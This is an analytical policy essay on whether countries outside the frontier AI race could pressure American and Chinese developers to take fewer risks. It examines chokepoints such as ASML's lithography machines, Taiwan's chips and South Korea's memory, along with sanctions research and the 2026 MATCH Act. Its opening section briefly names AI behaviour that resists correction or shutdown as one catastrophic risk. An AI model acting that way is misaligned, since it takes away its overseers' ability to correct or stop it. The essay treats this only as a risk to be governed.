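# What leverage countries outside the frontier AI race have over developers' risk-taking

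## What leverage over AI developers means and when a threat works

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The states that host them are called developer states, and in 2026 these are the United States and China. Ninety per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier models is in those two countries, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists dangers such as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A catastrophe of any of these kinds could reach countries that had no say in how the model was built.

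When a developer takes a risky step, such as training a much stronger model before it knows how to control one, the developer and its home state collect most of the gains, while every other country shares the danger. Economists call harm to people outside a decision a negative externality. Unlike a factory that pollutes a river and escapes the damage, an AI developer would also be harmed by a catastrophe it caused. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI of human-level generality. In this model, making the catastrophe larger does not slow the race, because each racer faces it whether it or its rival deploys first. The risk is therefore the same for both options and cancels out when the racer compares them. An outside penalty that fell only on the racer that took the step would not cancel out. This is the basic case for outsiders to use leverage,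 which is the ability to change another actor's decision by threatening a penalty or offering a benefit.

The gains from AI may be less lopsided than the simple picture suggests. Forethought, a research organization, points out that makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small fraction of the value they create, and that competing AI companies may bid each other's prices down. Most of the other things needed to profit from AI are outside the United States, so much of the surplus could arise there too. If so, outsiders have more to lose from obstructing AI.

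In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the idea of substantial outside influence on frontier development "untenable" today. He would rather see safety advocates work on how their own countries deploy AI. Whether he is right about influence depends on how much a given threat would harm each side.

### Who counts as an outsider

A non-developer state hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model where it is made. This definition follows an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, Kenya and Peru. They call these twenty jurisdictions "AI middle-powers" because each has a market, regional influence or a body of rules that gives it some say in how companies deploy AI. All twenty must govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax.

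The study counts a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model (one able to do a wide range of tasks) using more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold comes from Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their training runs below the threshold. One large enough run could qualify either country. France could then regulate a frontier model where it is developed, but it would gain no new leverage over OpenAI.

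Britain is harder to classify. The study counts it as an outsider, but Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London. Taken literally, a test based on headquarters might make Britain a developer state. The classification makes more sense if it is based on ownership, since DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company in California. British law applies to the London offices and the people in them, which gives Britain authority that most outsiders lack, but Alphabet could presumably move sensitive work to California if British rules became too strict.

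### Interdependence as a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the main theory of how states turn economic ties into threats. Trade, finance and communications run through networks that tend to concentrate. New users join the hub that already has the most users, the hub grows, and leaving it becomes expensive. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, began carrying messages for about 500 firms in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

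Businesses build such hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over one can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They distinguish both from two older kinds of economic power, which come from having a large market or from supplying a good that another country cannot buy elsewhere. Countries outside the AI race may hold any of these four kinds of power.

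To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey. Farrell and Newman write that in internet communications, the United States could oblige companies to hand over data but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut other countries off. A hub's location also doesn't determine who controls it. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but they attribute the power to exclude banks from it to the United States and its allies acting together. They say that only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China truly benefit from hubs, though other states may play "a disruptive role".

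### Two tests for a threat

A chokepoint, in the sense that matters for AI, is a point in a supply chain that buyers cannot soon replace or avoid. The force of the threat depends on how soon. Call the time a target needs to find or build a replacement its substitution time. A threat to cut the target off can then change its decision if

yearly cost of the cut-off × substitution time > value of the risky step to the target.

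This is the target's test. The sender, meaning the state that makes the threat, has a test of its own. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile if

sender's own losses + retaliation < cut in the risk × loss at stake.

If the target sees that the sender would lose by following through on a threat, it has good reason to treat the threat as a bluff. The sender's potential losses therefore matter, even though it loses almost nothing when a threat works at once.

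A cut-off can also lower the risk without the target's consent. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, distinguishes sanctions, which aim to change a government's mind, from strategic embargoes, which deny an adversary particular goods to delay its military progress. A chip embargo could work in this second way, by leaving the developer with fewer chips until it can replace them.

Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, set out similar conditions in *Challenges to Chokepoints* after interviewing former American and Dutch officials about export controls on Dutch chip-making machines. The chokepoint must be hard for the great power to replace, the great power must lose more from a cut-off than the holder does, and the holder must be able to withstand escalation. The second condition seems too strict. A state that feared a catastrophe enough could sensibly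 accept a greater loss than it inflicted, so long as the great power would lose more than it gained from the risky step. The escalation condition adds something that comparing each side's gains and losses leaves out, because a state can judge retaliation worth bearing and still be unable to bear it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer and its home state stand to gain $300 billion from a risky step, and an outsider threatens a cut-off that would cost them $100 billion a year until they build a substitute. They break even if that takes three years. If it takes two, defiance costs $200 billion and they do better to take the step. If it takes five, defiance costs $500 billion and the threat can succeed.

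Both sides of that comparison can change. Once the threat is made, a target that takes it seriously will begin stockpiling and looking for other suppliers, so a cut-off will do less damage as time passes. A race raises the value of the step, because holding back may mean that a rival gets there first. If the step is worth $600 billion, even the threat of the five-year cut-off fails.

The cut-off costs the sender $40 billion a year in lost sales, or $200 billion if it lasts the full five years. Retaliation costs another $200 billion. It need not take the form of tariffs. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe access to frontier models as something a producing state can withdraw in days, as happened in June 2026. Suppose the cut-off lowers the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, and that the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion. The cut-off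 then averts an expected loss of $500 billion, which is $100 billion more than the sender's total cost of $400 billion. That margin disappears if the reduction is only four-tenths of a point, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a tenth of a point.

### Why other states leave it to the sender

The whole world shares the $500 billion benefit, but one country bears the $400 billion cost. Suppose the sender would bear 2 per cent of the loss in a catastrophe. Its share of the benefit is then $10 billion, for which it pays $400 billion. A second country of the same size also gets $10 billion and pays nothing. Each country therefore wants someone else to act, a problem economists call free-riding. In this example, acting alone would be in a state's own interest only if it bore at least 80 per cent of the world's potential loss.

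Acting together may still not be worthwhile for the outsiders. If they bore 60 per cent of the potential loss, their joint benefit would be $300 billion, which is less than the cost, because the remaining $200 billion of safety benefits would go to the developer states they were trying to restrain. The result is sensitive to the value placed on the catastrophe. If the loss is put at $1,000 trillion, which someone worried about human extinction might think far too low, the share of the loss an outsider must bear to justify acting alone falls to 8 per cent. The European Union meets that threshold on its share of world income and India on its share of world population, but most countries fall short on both measures.

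Free-riders can also actively weaken the threat. A rival supplier that fills the gap profits from the sales the sender gives up and shortens the time the target needs to replace the sender's supply. If the rival's sales cut that time from five years to two, the threat in the example fails, however determined the sender is.

### Demands a target can meet

Even a threat that passes both tests needs a demand that both sides can check has been met. Neither side could tell when a developer had met a demand to "develop AI responsibly". A demand to train no model with more than a stated number of operations until inspectors have tested the previous one would be easier to check, but the developer state would have to give the inspectors access to data centres or chip records.

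Targets must also believe that complying will spare them. The political scientist Reid Pauly makes this the central point of *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion over nuclear weapons. Many targets have had reason to doubt it. In the 1970s and 1980s South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about their nuclear programme. Iraq destroyed its weapons programme and admitted inspectors after the Gulf War, but never gave a full account of its past. Its leaders came to think that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

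A government that used one chip embargo to pursue both AI safety and a trade dispute would put its target in South Africa's position. So would a loose group of governments imposing restrictions if one kept its restrictions after the others lifted theirs. Pauly recommends tying each punishment to a single demand and showing control over any partner who might undermine the deal.

He also argues that steps that make a threat more believable undermine belief in the coercer's promise to stop once the target complies. In his view, the United States has trouble coercing weak countries because of its strength. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* likewise argues that belief in such promises depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Small outsiders may have an advantage here, because Washington has less reason to fear that the Netherlands, once satisfied, will make further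 demands.

### How often economic pressure has worked

In the best-known count of economic sanctions, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and scored 40, about a third, as successes. Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted five, or about 4 per cent of the 115. He concluded that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others, the target had made no demonstrable concession in eight, six were not economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

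Much of the gap comes from how each side defines success. By 2014 the collection had grown to 224 episodes, and Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* still put the success rate at a third. He said that he and his co-authors applied "tolerant standards", counting a case as a success if the sender achieved part of its aim and sanctions contributed substantially. Pape asks whether sanctions achieved a political goal without help from force. His test is closer to the position of an outsider with no military option against the United States or China. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) gives a higher rate, about 40 per cent, as the academic consensus for "some meaningful behavioral change".

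The figures may understate how often threats work, since a threat that succeeds early never becomes a sanction. Hufbauer notes that South Korea and Taiwan gave up the pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s when sanctions were only a possibility. Pape excludes trade disputes from his count and accepts that economic pressure can be useful in them. An outsider would therefore do better if the developer state saw the demand as a condition of doing business rather than as an attack on its security.

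In Hufbauer's data, success varied with the size of the demand and with the target. Between 1970 and 2014, sanctions succeeded in 16 of the 35 episodes that sought modest policy changes, but in only 15 of the 53 that sought to disrupt a military adventure, weaken a military or force some other major change of policy. Halting a frontier training programme would surely count as a major change. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes against targets on cordial terms with the sender and 18 per cent against hostile ones. The rate was 47 per cent against democracies and 27 per cent against autocracies. On those numbers, most American allies would have better prospects with Washington than with Beijing. Hufbauer also found that adding countries to a coalition did not reliably help, because they tend to weaken the measures in order to agree on them.

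All these rates are a doubtful guide to AI because, in the great majority of the episodes, the target was much smaller than the sender, often by a factor of ten or more. A middle power pressing the United States or China would be smaller than its target.

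## Lithography machines: the Netherlands and ASML

The Netherlands has only 18 million people, but neither the United States nor China can yet replace its company ASML. ASML builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on the silicon wafers that factories cut into chips. If any single product could give a small country leverage over a great power, it would most likely be these machines. Dutch and American officials negotiated over their sale from 2022 to 2024, and those negotiations show how much influence the machines gave the Netherlands.

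### How the machines work

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects it off one, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The light hardens or softens the coating. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the exposed surface, strips off the rest of the coating and repeats the process. A chip of the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer generations) goes through more than 80 such steps, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute that argues for tighter export controls.

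Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The "immersion" versions, which sharpen the image with a layer of water between lens and wafer, suit generations from 40 down to 7 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and print the generations from 5 nanometres down, which include the best AI chips. A factory without EUV can get closer to those chips by exposing the same layer two, three or four times on an immersion machine, but this method, called multi-patterning, is expensive. The American Enterprise Institute report cites estimates that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, pays 40 to 50 per cent more for a 5-nanometre process than TSMC, its Taiwanese rival, and that as few as one chip in five works.

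Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by striking 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and heating them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Each machine costs between $150 million and $400 million.

### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

ASML's monopoly is partly an accident of American politics, as Dylan recounts in the interview study discussed in the previous section. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and the chipmaker Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss had their own consortium, and the two consortia merged in 1999. Intel wanted more suppliers, while tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, ASML's main competitors. ASML received a licence to use the American technology. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group,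 the leading American lithography company, which also held a licence.

ASML still builds EUV machines under the Department of Energy licence. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, using lasers from the German company Trumpf. Another subsidiary makes inspection tools in San Jose. Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors. American companies design the chips that run all of this equipment.

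These parts give the US government legal leverage over ASML. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can apply American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software.

### Bargaining over sales to China, 2022–2024

The Dutch government had stopped EUV exports to China by 2019, after American lobbying. Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist quoted in IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, says the two governments also agreed then that DUV exports did not need limits, because DUV machines could not make the most advanced chips. In 2022 SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips made without EUV machines, and the Americans made a second demand. Targets of coercion often fear that giving way will only bring further demands, as it did here.

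In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and urged allies to do the same. The restrictions hurt American suppliers first, and Lam Research the most. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, called them a "down payment" that proved his government had "skin in the game". The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that the United States could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too".

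President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished deal. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company had no representatives at the talks between the two governments, as Fortune (2023) reported. But officials Dylan interviewed remembered the company and the ministry joining calls together and negotiating jointly with the Americans.

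When the Dutch announced their controls in March, ASML told investors to expect no significant financial effect, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). The rules, which the government published in June, required a licence to export ASML's three most advanced immersion models, which can align a new circuit pattern over the previous one to within 1.5 nanometres. The requirement took effect in September, but that month the government granted licences that let shipments to China continue until January 2024. Reportedly, 21 DUV machines were shipped to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

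Washington responded in October 2023 by extending its own jurisdiction to older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, when the buyer meant to use them for advanced chips. American export law normally covers a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The new rule lowered that share to zero for these machines, so one American component was enough. Then in November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted Wennink about the shipments, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him too. The Dutch government revoked licences for two of the advanced models in January 2024.

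Fortune (2024) reported that by April the Americans were also pressing the Dutch to stop ASML from repairing machines it had already sold to China. In September 2024 the Netherlands added the American limits on ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines to its own rules. The American rule then stopped applying, which returned licensing decisions to the Dutch government. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied", according to Reuters.

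Throughout these two years, the Commerce Department could have used the foreign direct product rule to block Dutch sales outright. A former American official described this power to Dylan as a "pistol on the table". In December 2024, the department applied the rule to ASML's machines, covering re-exports from third countries.

### What the former officials said

Dylan spent a few weeks researching the negotiation and interviewing former senior Dutch and American officials. Dylan coded their answers on whether the Netherlands would have acted on the same timetable without American pressure, what gave the Dutch leverage, and why Washington did not use the foreign direct product rule sooner. The case was meant to be an easy test for the theory that chokepoints give leverage. If ASML gave the Dutch little leverage, weaker chokepoints elsewhere should give their owners less.

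The interviews supported the view that the Dutch would not have acted on their own when they did. Dick Schoof, Rutte's successor as prime minister, also said publicly that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). Officials on both sides named ASML as a source of Dutch leverage, but they also credited a small team of technically able Dutch officials and Rutte's personal attention.

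The Biden administration held back from using the foreign direct product rule mainly because of its commitment to its alliances. Some American officials also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several wished they had pushed harder and sooner. Dylan reports that the two governments had agreed on the whole timetable in advance, so the long gap between the January deal and the Dutch controls does not show that the Dutch won a concession.

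Only a few people can have been interviewed in a few weeks, and former officials have some reason to remember their restraint as generosity. The Dutch also made no threat. When Schreinemacher said the Americans "need us too", she was reminding them of their dependence without threatening a penalty. The interviews are therefore good evidence that the Netherlands did not frighten Washington just by having ASML, but weaker evidence about how Washington would react to an explicit ultimatum.

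The talks are also limited evidence of leverage over AI developers' risk-taking, because the Dutch were resisting an American demand about China, not asking American developers to take less risk. They stood to lose part of one company's sales, and a government that feared a catastrophe might accept losses that no Dutch government would accept to protect DUV exports. ASML clearly meets the first of Dylan's three conditions, that the great power cannot easily replace the product. Dylan thinks the Netherlands fails the other two, because a cut-off would hurt it at least as much as the United States, and because Washington could extend the dispute to finance or security, where the Dutch could not hold out.

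In a Leiden University thesis that draws partly on interviews with officials, van Veen proposes that a company like ASML adds to a small state's own power but reduces the power it gets from working with other states.

The controls had a large effect on China. The American Enterprise Institute report puts Chinese chip production at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the American-led industry, far below what Chinese AI companies need. The controls are an embargo in Pape's sense because they slow a developer state without persuading it to change course. The Netherlands enforces them from outside the race, and it can keep doing so because the United States, the other developer state, wants them.

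Ghori argues in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that this gives the Dutch government great power over the United States, since the balance between them would "shift overnight" if the Dutch government even hinted that it might relax the controls. The foreign direct product rule weakens the argument, because the United States could use it to forbid the sales itself. The threat would also be useless to a government worried about AI risk, because carrying it out would give Chinese developers more computing power and make the race closer.

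### A hypothetical halt in EUV shipments

Suppose instead that the Netherlands stopped all EUV exports until American developers agreed to let inspectors test each model before they trained a larger one. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, so at the prices above, the halt would delay between $10.5 billion and $28 billion in sales each year. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and those suppliers would bear much of the loss.

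If deliveries halted, machines already in factories would keep printing chips. As a hypothetical example, if 300 machines were in use and normal deliveries added 70 a year, there would be 370 after one year, 440 after two and 510 after three. With the halt there would still be 300, which is 19, 32 and 41 per cent fewer, respectively.

AI developers would notice the shortage later than these figures suggest, because chipmakers could switch capacity from phone and laptop chips to AI chips. If AI chips take up a fifth of EUV printing time and the need doubles every year, they require the equivalent of 60 machines at the start, 120 after one year and 240 after two. They would need more than the whole fleet only after about two years and four months, or later if chip designs improved. By then the Dutch would have held back more than 140 machines, worth at least $21 billion. The Dutch would start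 losing money immediately, years before the United States ran short of AI chips, although investors who expected the shortage would lower their valuations of AI companies well before it arrived.

Ending repairs would work faster. The Economist reported in July 2026 that ASML monitors its EUV machines online, is the only company able to move them, and has its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' factories. The available estimates of what happens without this help are for DUV machines in China, which need maintenance from ASML about every six months. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) estimates that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without that maintenance. If half the EUV machines in the example were out of use after eighteen months, AI chip production would by then need more capacity than the remaining 150 could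 supply. The US government could try to weaken the measure by ordering ASML's American subsidiaries to keep supplying parts and engineers.

The foreign direct product rule would help Washington less here than it did over China, because it can block ASML's shipments but not compel them. Withholding American light sources from ASML would only prolong the shortage. Washington would more probably respond with tariffs, financial restrictions or pressure on defence. In early 2026, President Trump threatened the Netherlands and other countries with higher tariffs for opposing his plan to annex Greenland, though he later backed down.

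A halt would also hit the wrong countries first. Tech Policy Press notes that ASML sells mostly to Asia and the United States and that its largest customer is TSMC. Taiwanese and Korean factories would therefore lose machines before American developers lost any chips. China would lose nothing, since it has no EUV machines. American officials would see the halt as slowing only their side of the race, and would be less willing to let developers pause. The Dutch could answer that objection by also ending DUV sales and repairs in China. The Netherlands is one of the few outside countries that could slow both developer states at once, but it would then face retaliation from both.

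### Rival machines

The halt would stop being effective once someone else could build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype. CNAS points out that Beijing has exaggerated such advances before, and that even on the reported schedule the machine will not be commercially viable before 2030. In immersion DUV, ASML competes with Nikon, and the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng has reportedly made a machine that SMIC is testing.

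US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June 2026 that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China. ASML denies this and told The Economist that it has never shipped an EUV machine or any specially designed part there. Without ASML's engineers, a single machine would be more useful for study than for production.

Canon has worked for years on nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly. The United States starts from a stronger position than China because Cymer's light sources and part of ASML's own research are based there. But it lacks the mirrors, and an American replacement for ASML would need Germany's Zeiss to supply them. A Dutch halt would therefore last much longer if Germany joined it than if Germany let Zeiss work with a new American builder.

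### The MATCH Act dispute of 2026

In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The ban would cover all immersion DUV machines (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). The former officials had kept the foreign direct product rule in reserve out of regard for allies, but the bill would set a deadline for using it. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to retain some discretion over how strictly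 it enforces the law.

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 and that more than 300 ASML machines operate there. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a complete ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. The servicing ban would initially affect China more than the sales ban, because two of its memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

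The Dutch government has objected to the bill since the spring, on grounds of sovereignty and money. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington and told reporters that the bill concerned "the core of our economy and our earning capacity" (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). On 26 November he told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) adds that the cabinet was already preparing for the bill to pass. ASML could absorb the loss of Chinese sales more easily than a year earlier, because it expected China to provide only about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales and demand for AI chips had just brought it a record quarter.

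The Dutch government wanted to keep selling machines that help a developer state make AI chips, and none of these objections concerned the dangers of AI. Reiners writes that European governments do not share Washington's wish to hold back Chinese AI, and that the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with American developers' closed models. European governments also have to consider that Beijing could punish the Netherlands if ASML stopped its repairs. When China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too.

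Five EU countries, including Germany and France, backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination. None of the officials quoted in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) threatened a countermeasure.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to force a change of policy. Even before the law took effect, people disagreed about whether it fitted ASML's situation. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* argues for using the company as leverage, but Tech Policy Press questions whether European countries can act together on export controls. Tom's Hardware reported that think tanks have also discussed a ban on European DUV exports.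 The ban would target China, so it would do part of what the MATCH Act demands.

The bill gained support in November after new revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had by then softened the servicing ban to let ASML repair restricted machines in China with American permission (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until the following year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). Sjoerdsma was returning to Washington that week to lobby against it.

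## Chip factories, memory and minerals: Taiwan, South Korea and the mining states

A halt in exports of finished chips would affect American developers as soon as a delivery failed to arrive, whereas a halt in Dutch machine exports would take years to leave them short of chips. Factories in Taiwan, nearly all owned by TSMC, make about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it so that data reaches it quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. Japanese companies lead in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires, and a few other countries dominate the supply of particular metals and gases.

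The shares in the table are approximate. The replacement times are rough estimates based on how long new plants take to build and how buyers coped with past shortages.

| Input | Main supplier | Role in AI computing | Buyers' stocks | Time to replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Taiwan, 90% | Essential | Small, since developers install chips as they arrive | Several years |
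| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, 80% | Essential | Small | Two to four years |
| Advanced photoresists | Japan, 90% | Essential to chipmaking | Months, since resists expire | Years |
| Refined rare earths | China, over 90% | Small amounts in magnets and machine parts | Months | Five years or more for the scarcest |
| Raw gallium | China, 98% | Power and optical chips, not processors | Months | One to three years |
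| Helium | United States first, Qatar about 30% | Cools wafers during manufacture | Weeks to months, since it leaks away | Months |
| Cobalt | Democratic Republic of Congo, 75% | Traces in chip wiring, some batteries | Months | Months to years |
| Nickel | Indonesia, 60% | Very little | Large | Months |

### Taiwan's chips and its deal with Washington

If Taiwan stopped exporting AI processors, existing data centres would keep running, but developers could hardly add to them. If their computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, they would have half of what they had planned after one year and a quarter after two. Washington could order TSMC's factory in Arizona to stay open, but that factory relies on engineers and suppliers from Taiwan, and building enough others would take years. The target would therefore have more reason to give in to a Taiwanese threat than to a Dutch one.

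The risk of American retaliation makes it difficult for Taiwan to use its chip supply as leverage. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks, though no treaty requires it. Many people in Taiwan call TSMC a "silicon shield", on the theory that the United States would defend the island partly to protect its own chip supply. On that theory, a Taiwanese government that cut off the supply would remove one of the reasons for the United States to defend the island. Chatham House, a London think tank, also treats TSMC as a strategic asset for Taiwan, though one exposed to any conflict with China.

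Taiwan has used chip exports as leverage against a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had ordered Taiwan's representative office to leave the capital. Two days later, after South Africa asked for talks, Taiwan suspended the limits.

In trade talks with Washington, Taiwan was the side under threat. The Trump administration had put a 20 per cent tariff on its goods and was preparing another on chips. A memorandum of 15 January 2026 capped the general tariff at 15 per cent. In exchange, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further investment. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet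 on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan agreed in a February trade deal to cut or abolish 99 per cent of its tariff barriers, and it plans to buy about $85 billion of American fuel, aircraft and equipment by 2029.

The memorandum's chip terms matter most for leverage. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of any future chip tariff. Once the plant opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could bring in 25,000 a month during construction and 15,000 afterwards. The American plant would then make 40 per cent of what the company could sell in the United States without paying the tariff. A halt in Taiwan would stop only the other 60 per cent, so Taiwan has in effect agreed to help pay for factories that would weaken its threat of a halt.

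Taiwan held out on some points. In autumn 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick proposed that American factories make half the chips Americans use, and Cheng Li-chiun, the vice-premier who led Taiwan's negotiators, said Taiwan would not agree. Focus Taiwan reported that she also said the memorandum set no deadline for the $250 billion. In June 2026 she asked Washington to settle Taiwan's quotas and exemptions before imposing any chip tariff. Until then, she hoped the tariff would come "the later the better", in the words of CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). Her stated aim throughout was fair treatment for Taiwanese companies in America, according to DIGITIMES's *美國關稅不確定性消除？* (2026). Neither American fact sheet mentions any limit on how developers build AI.

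The US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, after Taiwan had made its concessions. The administration then found another legal basis for tariffs. In November it proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, but kept the 15 per cent cap for Taiwan and South Korea (The Korea Times, *US proposes tariffs over excess production*, 2026).

### South Korea's memory and its alliance

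South Korea's hold on memory is less complete, because the third maker, Micron, is American. But Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, and could not soon replace its two larger South Korean rivals. South Korea's greater weakness is again defence, because it depends on its alliance with the United States, which stations about 28,500 troops in the country, to deter nuclear-armed North Korea.

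South Korea's deal with Washington shows what it valued. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) lists $350 billion of South Korean investment, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. Seoul also promised to buy $25 billion of American arms by 2030. The United States lowered its tariff on South Korean cars to 15 per cent and capped the general tariff at the same rate. It approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines, supported a process leading to uranium enrichment there, and repeated its pledge to defend the country, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Only the United States could give South Korea most of these things, and a memory embargo would put them all at risk.

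An AI processor is useless without its memory, so either Taiwan or South Korea could delay American developers on its own, but the two would be harder to punish if they acted together. They bargained separately, and on chip tariffs South Korea secured only a promise of terms no worse than those in any later deal covering at least as much chip trade, a clause evidently written with Taiwan in mind.

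The first $2.4 billion went towards a gas-fired power plant in Texas that will supply AI data centres, so South Korea is now paying to help American developers expand. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reports that Trump threatened to double tariffs unless Seoul joined a $54 billion gas project in Alaska. A South Korean lawmaker had said in September that Washington wanted more than the agreed $350 billion, according to The Korea Times' *US pressing Seoul to expand investment beyond promised $350 billion* (2026). Pauly's point about assurances applies here with the roles reversed, because South Korea complied and the United States kept its tariff cap but went on making threats.

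Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects Washington to react even if middle powers only pool their own AI projects. Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, put tariffs on foreign semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to treat their place in the chip supply chain as leverage, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. This advice suits governments that want secure access to AI, but may not suit one that expects an AI catastrophe.

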